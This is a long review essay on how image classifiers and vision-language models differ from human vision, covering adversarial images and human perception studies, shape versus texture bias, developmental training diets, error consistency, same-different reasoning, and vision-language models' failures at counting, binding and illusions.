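
(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The measure gives 3 for three equal variances, but about 1.4 for variances of 10, 1 and 1, because most of the variation lies in one direction. It gave about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, and about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

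A set that spreads in nearly every direction comes close to every point in the space. If "cat" covers that much of image space, then any picture of a dog or an aeroplane is close to an image that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence. The theory predicts that networks with smaller manifolds should be harder to fool, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks. Even the most robust ones had a participation ratio of about 250. Most samples looked like static to people, but a few classes in the most robust networks gave recognisable dogs, deer and horses. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, had the same problem. Its manifold for a typed string of gibberish was about as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

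The gap between 3,060 and 10 probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. The human figure comes from photographs rather than human judgements, and people also recognise cats in cartoons, in false colours and through static. The samples also start as static, which varies in almost every direction, so if a tiny adjustment turns it into a "cat", they will keep most of that variation. It is still remarkable that a tiny adjustment is enough, and nobody would expect a person to see a cat after it. But the measurement describes the weakness more than it explains it, because either non-robust features or superposition could produce a large manifold.

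### What people see in these images

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment with a simulated retina that Firestone cites as a fair comparison. The researchers showed pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". They designed each alteration to a picture to fool ten networks at once and let pixel values change by up to 32 on a scale of 255, which is enough to notice.

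People made more mistakes with these pictures than with controls that had the same alteration upside down, so the added noise alone can't explain the effect. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They were more likely than chance to choose the label the alteration favoured, though the effect was reliable only when they answered quickly. With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object.

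Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people unlimited time but mostly used a different kind of image, abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects. When people had to guess which of two labels the machine had chosen, they got 74% right. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people beat chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) show in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this last figure is easy to misread. It counts everyone who matched the machine on at least two of 48 images, plus half of those who matched it on only one. By that standard, about 45% of people choosing labels at random would count as agreeing with the machine. On average, participants chose the machine's label for about 10% of the images, where chance is 2%. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with it on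 most images.

How often people agreed with the network also depended on the alternative labels they were offered. The network labeled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". People may choose "volcano" over "penguin" just because volcanoes are orange, so Dujmović and colleagues offered alternatives that fit the picture equally well, such as "table lamp" and "missile".

| Images and choice | Source | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
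|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns; network's label or a random one | Zhou and Firestone | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns; network's first or second choice | Zhou and Firestone | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns; 48 labels | Zhou and Firestone | 10% | 2% |
| Altered handwritten digits; nine options | Zhou and Firestone | 16% | 11% |
| Patterns; four labels, three of them random | Dujmović and colleagues | 49.8% | 25% |
| Patterns; four labels that all fit | Dujmović and colleagues | 28.5% | 25% |

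The network, by contrast, was over 99% confident of its answer when choosing among 1,000 labels. Dujmović and colleagues also made static-like images by following the gradient, and people agreed with the network at exactly the rate expected from guessing. Choosing patterns that fooled at least nine out of ten networks did not raise agreement either. With well-matched labels, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance. This counts against the idea that whatever networks share must also mean something to people.

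Zhou and Firestone reasonably reply that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be it, as when a cloud looks like a dog, but a classifier can't express this difference in its answer because it can only choose from a list of labels. This reply is more convincing for the volcano than for the static, where people found no resemblance.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda image, even when offered the label. They point out that such changes may be too fine for the eye to see, or even for a monitor to display. If so, people are immune because of the format of the input, which tells us little about how they recognise animals. Dujmović and colleagues answer that other attacks use changes anyone can see, such as a new colour or pose, and still fool only the machine.

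### Biased in the same direction, but not fooled

The best evidence that people respond to small alterations comes from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted, and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. The photograph might show something else. One version had an alteration that pushed networks towards "cat", and the other had the same alteration flipped left to right. The maximum change to any pixel value ranged from 2 to 16 out of 255, depending on the trial.

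People picked the version the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than they would have by chance. The bias appeared for all four target classes and grew with the size of the alteration. It was about the same when the second version was altered towards a third class, so people weren't just picking the picture that looked less like its true subject. The pictures that swayed people most also tended to sway a network that wasn't used to make them. With nearly 400 people in each experiment, this is strong evidence that some adversarial patterns carry information that both people and machines are sensitive to.

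People's choices don't show that the pictures fooled them. Both versions showed the same object, so that object couldn't guide the choice, and the question forced people to use whatever was left. They might pick one photograph of an elephant as slightly more clock-like without doubting that it showed an elephant. A network under attack, by contrast, changes its answer. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a standard classifier got 94.1% of ordinary pictures right, but only 0.7% when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

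Adversarial images come closer to fooling people who see them only briefly, but the effect is modest. Veerabadran and colleagues put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. They also gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs in pictures with the larger alterations. The error rate was 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control. The researchers accept that some of this difference may come from the alteration hiding useful parts of the picture.

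People and classifiers thus seem to share some sensitivity to these patterns but give them very different weight. The shared bias makes it less likely that the patterns are meaningless quirks of machines. The difference in weight is still good evidence that people and classifiers process images differently, at least where the alteration is large enough to see. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain may protect people during longer viewing, when the connections have time to act. The classifiers in their study had no such connections.

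### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

A useful experiment would combine Nakkiran's method with Veerabadran and colleagues' test. People would compare photographs with two kinds of alteration of equal size, one that transfers between networks and one built to fool a single network. If ordinary adversarial images contain real features, people should lean towards the target class only when the alteration is the kind that transfers. If both kinds sway people equally, or neither does, the link between transfer and real features would look much weaker. The human studies so far compared alterations with flipped copies of themselves, which rules out a general effect of noise but not the possibility that people respond equally to both kinds.

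To test whether superposition makes classifiers vulnerable to adversarial images, researchers would need to reduce it in a full-sized classifier without adversarial training and see whether attacks become harder. In the tiny networks, reducing superposition made attacks much harder. If it made little difference in a full-sized classifier, superposition would be a minor cause at most.

The difference in weight also needs to be measured on a common scale. Researchers could increase the same alteration step by step and record the size at which a person and a network each give the wrong label half the time, when choosing from the same list. Repeating this at several exposure times would show how much of people's resistance depends on having time to look. Running it on current vision-language models would update the comparison, since all these human tests used older image classifiers.

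## Architecture or training diet: what controlled comparisons in vision show

Image classifiers may give faint patterns more weight than people do because of their architecture or the pictures they learned from. Researchers can separate these causes by training one architecture on different sets of pictures, then different architectures on the same pictures, and seeing which change brings the errors closer to people's. Most have measured whether a network goes by an object's shape or its surface, which is simpler than measuring a full error pattern.

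### The cat in elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) used pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another. They showed a cat with elephant skin to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (CNN), which slides the same small filters across every part of a picture. The network gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, followed by "indri", a kind of lemur, and "black swan". Those three labels totaled 99.9%, leaving about 0.1% for all other labels, including cats.

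Researchers use such pictures to calculate a network's shape bias:

shape bias = answers that match the shape ÷ answers that match either the shape or the texture

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report a shape-bias score of about 0.96 for adults and between 0.2 and 0.4 for most networks. The score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. In a test of 1,200 pictures, a network that matched the shape 30 times, the texture 10 times and neither the rest of the time would still score 0.75.

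Geirhos and Michaelis then trained the same architecture on a restyled version of ImageNet, in which texture no longer predicted the label. The network learned to classify by shape, so the architecture had not forced it to prefer texture. Children don't learn from pictures like these, but Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that milder changes, such as adding blur, noise and colour distortion to ordinary training photographs, also made networks rely more on shape, and that the effects added up. Training on random crops, a common practice, had the opposite effect, perhaps because a tight crop of a cat can contain plenty of fur but no outline.

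Very large models also tend to prefer shape. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 0.87 for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. A vision transformer is a network that cuts a picture into patches and lets each patch draw on all the others. But ViT-22B differs from ResNet-50 in size, data and architecture, so we can't tell from its score which of these matters.

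### Did the networks really rely on texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find three faults in the mixed-picture test. The "texture" often includes colours and pieces of outline. It also covers the background, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

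Their own test removes one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as an ear or a wheel. They tested 20 people and 12 networks.

| Observer | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
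|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

(Each figure is the share of the observer's normal accuracy that remained.)

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape. That is reasonable from ResNet-50's results alone, but when texture was smoothed, the network lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost only 2%. A network can rely more on local shape than on texture and still use texture far more than people do. Shuffling pieces of an image also creates artificial edges between them, which may lower networks' accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

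Modern training more than doubled the performance ResNet-50 kept after the finest shuffle, without changing its architecture. But EfficientNet, another convolutional network, still did badly, so better training doesn't help every design equally. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. The medical networks tended to depend on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images tended to depend on texture, perhaps because a field of crops has no characteristic outline.

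### Growing up with poor eyesight

Newborn babies see a blurred world with little colour or contrast. Lu and colleagues gathered measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to process a network's training photographs, so that the pictures improved as training went on. They made three adjustments:

- Blur decreases as the sharpness of human sight increases.
- Colour fades in. Each picture is a mixture, (1 − S) × grey version + S × colour version, where S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.
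- Contrast sensitivity grows. A program splits the picture into waves, from coarse to fine, and deletes those too weak for a viewer of that age. The cut-off is proportional to 1 − C, where C is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and it also falls as training goes on.

All the networks were then tested on clear pictures. After ordinary training on 1.5 million photographs, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the developmental diet raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. A third, tuned to favour shape, raised shape bias to 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old.

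The diet also raised the shape bias of all eight other architectures tested, including convolutional networks and transformers. Shuffling the simulated ages, which gave the network the same range of degraded pictures in random order, lowered its shape bias, so the order matters as well as the mixture. Blur, which earlier researchers had mostly credited, gave a shape bias of only 0.41 on its own, while the contrast adjustment alone gave 0.73.

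A harder test hides a simple shape in the layout of a natural scene. The network with the strongest diet named the hidden shape in 36.2% of pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much larger model that is now outdated. A network trained on restyled photographs named it in only 14.3%, even though such networks have a high shape bias. So a high score on the mixed pictures doesn't guarantee that a network sees overall shape. The diet also improved accuracy on adversarial images, from 11% to 39% at the strongest setting of one attack, though the network was still wrong most of the time.

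Lu and colleagues chose their settings by searching for a good balance of shape bias and accuracy, and many of their comparisons rest on one trained network per condition. However, they reused the settings on other datasets and architectures without retuning, which makes a lucky choice of settings unlikely. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) supports the general idea with a different method. It reports that networks trained on unlabelled videos, with colour and sharpness limited to resemble a baby's vision, handled corrupted pictures better.

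### Do people and networks miss the same pictures?

A network can rely mainly on shape, as people do, and still fail on different pictures than people do. The usual check is error consistency (κ), which measures how much two observers agree beyond chance. Wolff and colleagues used a standard set of 17 experiments in which people saw distorted or restyled pictures for 200 milliseconds.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
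|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, shown blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

ViT-22B has a much stronger shape bias than OpenCLIP but slightly lower error consistency, so the two measures can come apart.

Researchers who adapted Imagen, a picture generator, to classify pictures had suggested that it made humanlike errors because it was trained to generate pictures and not just to label them. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the test pictures for OpenCLIP, without retraining it, its error consistency rose above Imagen's and the remaining gap to people halved. The best amount of blur roughly matched what the eye and the early stages of human vision pass on in a 200-millisecond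 glimpse. Much of the apparent effect of the training objective may therefore have come from the input format. Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, which may explain part of the rise, since a gap in accuracy limits error consistency.

This result complicates the case for training diet. Earlier networks trained on blurred pictures stayed below 0.2, possibly because the training taught them to cope with blur and so changed their errors. But the result doesn't account for the effect of the developmental diet, because Lu and colleagues tested their networks on clear pictures. Those networks had learned a lasting preference for shape, whereas OpenCLIP's depended on the filter.

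The newest figures come from *More Accurate, Less Human*, which compared 45 models with ten people on black silhouettes. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.489. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, four commercial ones, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded that level, with the highest values between 0.54 and 0.59. The other 30 had a median of 78% of the human level. The best current models can thus share people's errors about as much as people share each other's, at least when shape is the only cue. But the test had only 80 images, so the estimates are rough, and the companies don't publish enough about these models to show what made them humanlike.

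Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of distortions in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* and found that no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. They grouped pictures by how hard people found them and left out those that people could only guess. Models trained on pictures and text together were the most consistently humanlike. The ranking of convolutional networks and transformers reversed between moderately hard and very hard pictures, though the paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other about which did better at which level. A ranking of architectures at one level of difficulty may therefore not hold at another.

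### Comparisons of many models

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with people at choosing the odd one out of three objects, a task with no objectively right answer. Changing the training objective while keeping other settings fixed made a significant difference to how well networks matched people, but changing the architecture didn't. The number of weights made no difference either. A model's accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of only 0.099 with its agreement with human choices, so it accounts for about 1% of the variation between models.

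The silhouette study supports the same conclusion. Its simpler image networks mostly had similar architectures, but those trained to match pictures with captions tended to share more of people's errors. The two networks that scored lowest on this measure were trained to fill in hidden patches. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses people's odd-one-out choices to adjust the features of an already trained network. The adjusted features agreed better with people's judgements and also improved performance on several other tasks.

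Comparisons with brain data also suggest that architecture plays a small role. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that networks with different architectures, tasks and data learn some of the same features, and that these shared features match human brain scans best. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* summarises earlier work as showing that data and objective often matter more than architecture for a model's similarity to brains and behaviour.

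To test architecture directly, Veerabadran and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a transformer-like one on the same data, to almost the same accuracy. The networks' shape biases were 41.7% and 46.9%, respectively. This gap of about 5 points is much smaller than the 36 points that even the mildest developmental diet added to ResNet-50, although the two comparisons used different training sets. Architecture still affected how people judged the networks' adversarial pictures. When people compared two pictures aimed at the same wrong label, they more often chose the one made with the transformer-like network as the better example of that label.

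These comparisons can't rule out a large effect of architecture, because they mostly cover similar designs. Most of these networks pass signals forward once, with no feedback connections like those in the brain. The strongest argument that architecture matters comes from a task that seemed to require such connections.

### Same or different

In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks on 23 puzzles made of simple outlines. The networks learned many puzzles about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes is in the middle. They were worse at judging whether two shapes were the same, and on some of these puzzles they barely beat chance.

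The puzzles used different drawings, which might have explained the gap. Ricci and colleagues therefore made one set of pictures for both questions. Each picture contained small checkered patterns, and a network had to say either whether they were side by side or one above the other, or whether any two were identical. Networks learned the position question almost at once. When the pictures were larger, more than half of the training runs on the sameness question never did better than chance, even after 20 million examples. Making the patterns larger did not have this effect. Since a larger picture has many more positions for the patterns, this suggests that the networks were learning a separate template for each pair of positions rather than a general rule about sameness.

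People needed about six examples to learn the puzzle that was hardest for the networks, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Firestone counted this as a deep difference because his usual explanations for more superficial differences didn't apply. People did better than the networks, so giving the networks human limits wouldn't close the gap. Both chose between the same two answers, and nothing in the drawings seemed to favour people. Other animals can also do the task, and newborn ducklings can learn sameness from a single example.

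Later networks solved the basic puzzle. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that deeper convolutional networks exceed 99% accuracy, while the shallower AlexNet stays at chance. Architecture therefore mattered, since depth is part of it, but the deeper networks succeeded without feedback. They also needed a lot of training. According to *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, one team got above 95% on four of the puzzles with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 400,000 pictures.

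High scores didn't show that these networks had learned the general rule. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) recounts that Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers found such networks often failed when the shapes were replaced by lines or arrows. But *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports that some transformers already trained on other pictures transferred the rule to new kinds of picture almost perfectly. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that even convolutional networks succeeded when trained by meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks and gets better at learning new ones. This is strong evidence against a fixed limit in the architecture.

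Current vision-language models can match more abstract relations, though not perfectly. In one test from *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), a model sees three red squares and three blue triangles, then chooses between three green circles, which match in number, and five red squares, which match in appearance. In all three families of openly available models, larger models chose the matching number 30 to 73 percentage points more often than smaller ones. The most advanced models made more mistakes on number than on the study's other relations.

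Firestone was right that the difference went deeper than the test conditions, but it was between people and particular trained networks. The remaining difference is mostly in how many examples each needs. Feedback may still explain why people need so few. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components* reports that electrical activity in people's brains differs between judging sameness and judging position, and interprets this as a sign of feedback, working memory and attention. That is evidence about how people do the task, but it doesn't show that a system without feedback couldn't learn from as few examples.

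### Whether evolution is part of the diet

The count of six examples also leaves out the learners' history. The people had been looking at things for years, and even a newborn duckling has a brain shaped by evolution, whereas Ricci and colleagues' networks started from random weights. Earlier training on photographs is a closer equivalent to that history, and networks with such training later transferred the rule.

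If evolution counts as part of the diet, the brain's inborn wiring is learned from past experience, and the line between architecture and diet depends on when learning is taken to begin. The developmental diet blurs the line too. A baby's poor eyesight comes from an immature eye and brain, so Lu and colleagues' pictures imitate the effects of a changing architecture. For an experiment, it is enough to define architecture as whatever is fixed before training, but the results then won't show where people's own preference for shape came from.

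### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could train three architectures (a convolutional network, a transformer and a network with feedback) on each of three diets (ordinary photographs, the developmental diet and video from cameras worn by children). They would train each of the nine combinations several times, with the same objective and amount of training throughout. The networks and a group of people would then classify the same new pictures, with the networks' versions filtered to match what a person sees in a glimpse.

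If diet matters most, error consistency with people should vary much more between diets than between architectures. If feedback matters most, the networks that have it should have the highest error consistency with people on every diet. If feedback helps only with some diets, neither factor alone could explain the errors.

The test would need many pictures, because estimates of error consistency are noisy. It should also check whether the same networks can learn sameness from six examples, since the evidence for feedback is strongest on that task.

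## Do vision-language models fail to see, or fail to report what they see?

A vision-language model can get a question about a picture wrong because it lost the relevant detail, or because it kept the detail but didn't use it. This distinction hardly arises for an image classifier, whose answer comes straight from its visual features. A vision-language model passes its visual features to a language model, which has also learned from text which answers are likely.

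### From pixels to words

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, describe three parts that most openly available vision-language models share:

1. A vision encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers that describes the patch in its surroundings.
2. A connector converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for text tokens.
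3. The language model processes these visual tokens together with the question and writes an answer.

Detail can disappear at any stage. Shrinking a picture to fit the encoder may close a narrow gap between two circles. The encoder may record that there is a dog but not how many legs it has. The connector may distort what the encoder recorded, and the language model may not use the information it receives. In many models the encoder also processes the image without access to the question, so it can't capture the relevant part in more detail.

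### Touching circles and extra legs

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four commercial models on seven simple tasks inspired by eye tests. Asked whether two circles touched or overlapped, the models were right 86.7% of the time on average, where guessing would score 50%. Asked how many times two lines crossed (zero, one or two), they were right 56.8% of the time, where guessing would score 33%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 77.8% over all the tasks. Most models did better when the shapes were further apart, and some then scored nearly 100%, so those models had understood the questions.

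The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read one fact from a network's internal activity. Probes on two small open models solved the circle and line tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. This suggests that the encoders kept the detail and the language models failed to use it. But the commercial models' internal activity isn't public, so their errors may have had another cause.

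A year later Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added one leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged dogs. Five leading models counted correctly in every unaltered picture they were tested on, but in only 2.1% of the altered ones, where they usually gave the animal's normal number of legs. Across seven kinds of altered picture, including logos, flags and chessboards, their accuracy averaged 17.1%. People who answered under time pressure scored between about 45% and 96%, so hurried people make some of these errors too.

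### What current models still miss

All those models are now out of date. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 newer ones on 136 families of four questions, each with a starting question and three close variants. The five best models could solve every family when they had four attempts, but averaged only about 86% when they had to be right every time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers.

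A model that succeeds on some attempts can probably extract the detail it needs, although a correct count can also be luck. The best models' remaining errors therefore look more like inconsistent use of this ability than an inability to see the detail.

Models do worse on other tests. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 questions chosen because people find them easy, and reports consistent weaknesses in current models. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) adapts tests that psychologists use on people. The best of the 39 models it tested, GPT-5.5, scored 55.9%, well below people. When models had to judge whether two pictures showed the same object, most scored 30% to 60%, while guessing would score about 3%. The paper takes these scores as evidence that models lack genuine reasoning. But 3% is the chance of guessing five yes-or-no answers correctly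 in a row, so the test probably required five correct judgements for each point. If so, and if errors were independent, the models got roughly 79% to 90% of the single comparisons right, which is still poor for such an easy task but would explain the scores.

### Information that the answer doesn't use

Fu and colleagues measured how much an encoder records that the full model doesn't use. In one task, a dot marks a point in one picture, and the model has to choose the matching point from four lettered dots in another picture of the same scene. To read the encoder directly, the researchers compared its numbers for the first dot with its numbers for each of the four, and picked the most similar. They then put the question to a full model built on the same encoder, once with the pictures and once with a blank image. These are the results for an encoder called DINOv2:

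| Task | Encoder read directly | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point between two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match the same part on two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match the style of a painting | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

In the two matching tasks with dots, the full model did no better with the pictures than without them. The direct comparison still worked on activity from the connector and from most layers of the language model, so the detail was still present there. When Fu and colleagues retrained an equal number of weights in each of the three parts, retraining the language model usually helped most.

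It is more accurate, though, to say that the language model had not learned to make the comparison than that it saw the match and failed to report it. The direct reading works because the researchers decided which points to compare and how, which is a large part of the task. The light that reaches a person's eye also carries far more detail than the person notices. If the model only had trouble with the question, a better prompt should have helped, but prompts tuned on 1,000 examples, with the model's weights frozen, raised scores only slightly. The failure therefore can't be attributed to an awkward test under Millière and Rathkopf's condition that removing the demand should improve performance.

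The language model isn't always the source of the failure. Takishita, Gala and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that it can also enrich weak visual features. Fu and colleagues also used small, older models, but newer ones show a similar gap.

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the gap depends partly on whether the thing in the picture has a name. They gave models matching tasks with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model, using the better of its scores with and without step-by-step reasoning.

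| What the model had to match | Model's answers | Internal activity read directly |
|---|---|---|
| Common shapes, such as stars | 99.9% | 100% |
| Made-up squiggles | 57.1% | 86.1% |
| Celebrities' faces | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Strangers' faces | 65.7% | 74.1% |
| Object parts with names, such as pedals | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Object parts without names | 47.9% | 61.6% |

The model seems to match shapes by naming each one and comparing the names. When it has no suitable word, it invents a poor description, which may be why reasoning step by step lowered its score on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%. Teaching models arbitrary names for the squiggles closed much of the gap. Training them directly on the matching task worked even better, and those models apparently didn't rely on names. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the failure is a learned shortcut, not a limit of the architecture, which fits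 the view that errors reflect how a system was trained.

Names don't explain everything in the table, because the direct readings also fall when names are missing. For faces, the readings fall almost as much as the answers do, so much of this model's trouble with strangers' faces must arise before it chooses an answer.

### When knowledge overrides the picture

Prior knowledge could explain why a model doesn't use some of the visual information it has. In the study of altered pictures, 75.7% of all answers were the ones Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge, such as three stripes for an Adidas logo altered to have four. A probe on vision encoders counted the animals' legs with 95.3% accuracy. As in McCoy and colleagues' cipher tests, a strong expectation seems to have outweighed an imperfect reading of the evidence. Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the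 image barely helped.

To find out what triggers the expectation, Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of answers that gave the expected but wrong number fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. This implies that other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. Many answers changed from the expected number to a different wrong one, so the models must also have been poor at counting, which their prior knowledge had hidden.

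The expectation can also come from the picture itself rather than from the Internet. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models gave the number that fitted the pattern in 43.5% of their answers. Vo and colleagues didn't establish whether the same pictures misled people.

Expectations can produce correct answers as well. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on a multiple-choice counting task after the researchers removed the images, because the test's fixed layout revealed the answers. On other tasks, removing the images lowered scores by up to 60 percentage points. Researchers therefore need to run a vision test without images before they can interpret a model's correct answers.

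### Too many objects at once

To see a red square beside a green circle, an observer has to register which colour goes with which shape. Psychologists call this binding. People usually do it by attending to objects one at a time. When they don't have time to do this, they sometimes combine features of different objects. For example, they may report a red square when the picture contained a green square and a red circle.

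Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested whether models have the same problem. They had GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet search for a target among 4 to 50 other objects. In the easier of two tasks, all four models could always tell whether a group of red circles contained a green one, however large the group. In the harder task, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified the target. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. People show the same contrast when they have to answer quickly.

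In a counting task with 1 to 20 objects, the models were accurate up to about five and much worse from six onwards. People can reliably judge quantities of up to four to six objects at a glance. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all were identical. Campbell and colleagues expected this because objects with different features should interfere with one another less inside the network.

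These results fit the binding account, but the search task doesn't rule out blurred vision. Every easy search depended on colour, while the hard ones also required telling shapes apart. A model with blurred vision could spot a green patch in a crowded image and still confuse a small L with a T. A search for an L among Ts of the same colour would have distinguished the two explanations.

A description task provides better evidence. In each scene, Campbell and colleagues counted the sets of three objects where one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. With such a set, a model can easily report a yellow X that isn't there. The models made more errors in scenes with more of these sets. Showing pairs of objects in separate images raised GPT-4V's accuracy at listing every object's features from 85% to 100%.

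On this account, the errors are a side effect of a good way to represent the world. A system with a separate feature for every combination, such as "red square" and "green circle", would never mix them up, but it couldn't apply what it knew about red things to a new shape. Assouel, Campbell and Webb looked inside models in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) and found that the models use positions as labels to keep track of objects. They traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism, which is stronger evidence than a similarity in scores.

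The models made errors like those of hurried people, even though they weren't hurried. Campbell and colleagues asked them to describe each object before answering. A person could have used this step to look at the objects one at a time, but the models could only work from the visual tokens they already had. This suggests that people and models differ in how they can use extra time, even if their first impressions go wrong in similar ways.

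Difficulty with binding may also explain some current failures. For one of Kelly and colleagues' published questions, a model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which requires matching colours to positions. That difficulty can't easily explain the miscounted legs, since a three-legged bird has fewer legs than the number at which models usually start to fail.

### Illusions and their ordinary twins

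If a model is fooled by the same illusions as a person, it may process pictures in a similar way. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) cites earlier studies in which networks trained on images showed humanlike responses to colour illusions and to the scintillating grid, where dots seem to flash at the points where lines cross. Vision-language models' answers are harder to interpret because these models, unlike those networks, were also trained on text about illusions.

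The Ebbinghaus illusion consists of two equal circles, one surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. The second looks bigger. Many web pages show this figure and explain that the two circles are equal. A model could therefore recognise the figure and repeat the explanation without comparing the two circles.

Ullman tested this by making, for each of ten well-known illusions, a similar picture with no illusion in it. In the altered Ebbinghaus figure, one circle really is bigger. The altered version of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit shows just a duck. If a model reports an illusion in one of these pictures, Ullman calls the mistake an illusion-illusion. The study also included simple control pictures.

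GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro generally recognised the real illusions, but also reported illusions in most of the twins and some of the controls. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they reported illusions in all or nearly all the twins. Five weaker models did poorly on all three kinds of picture.

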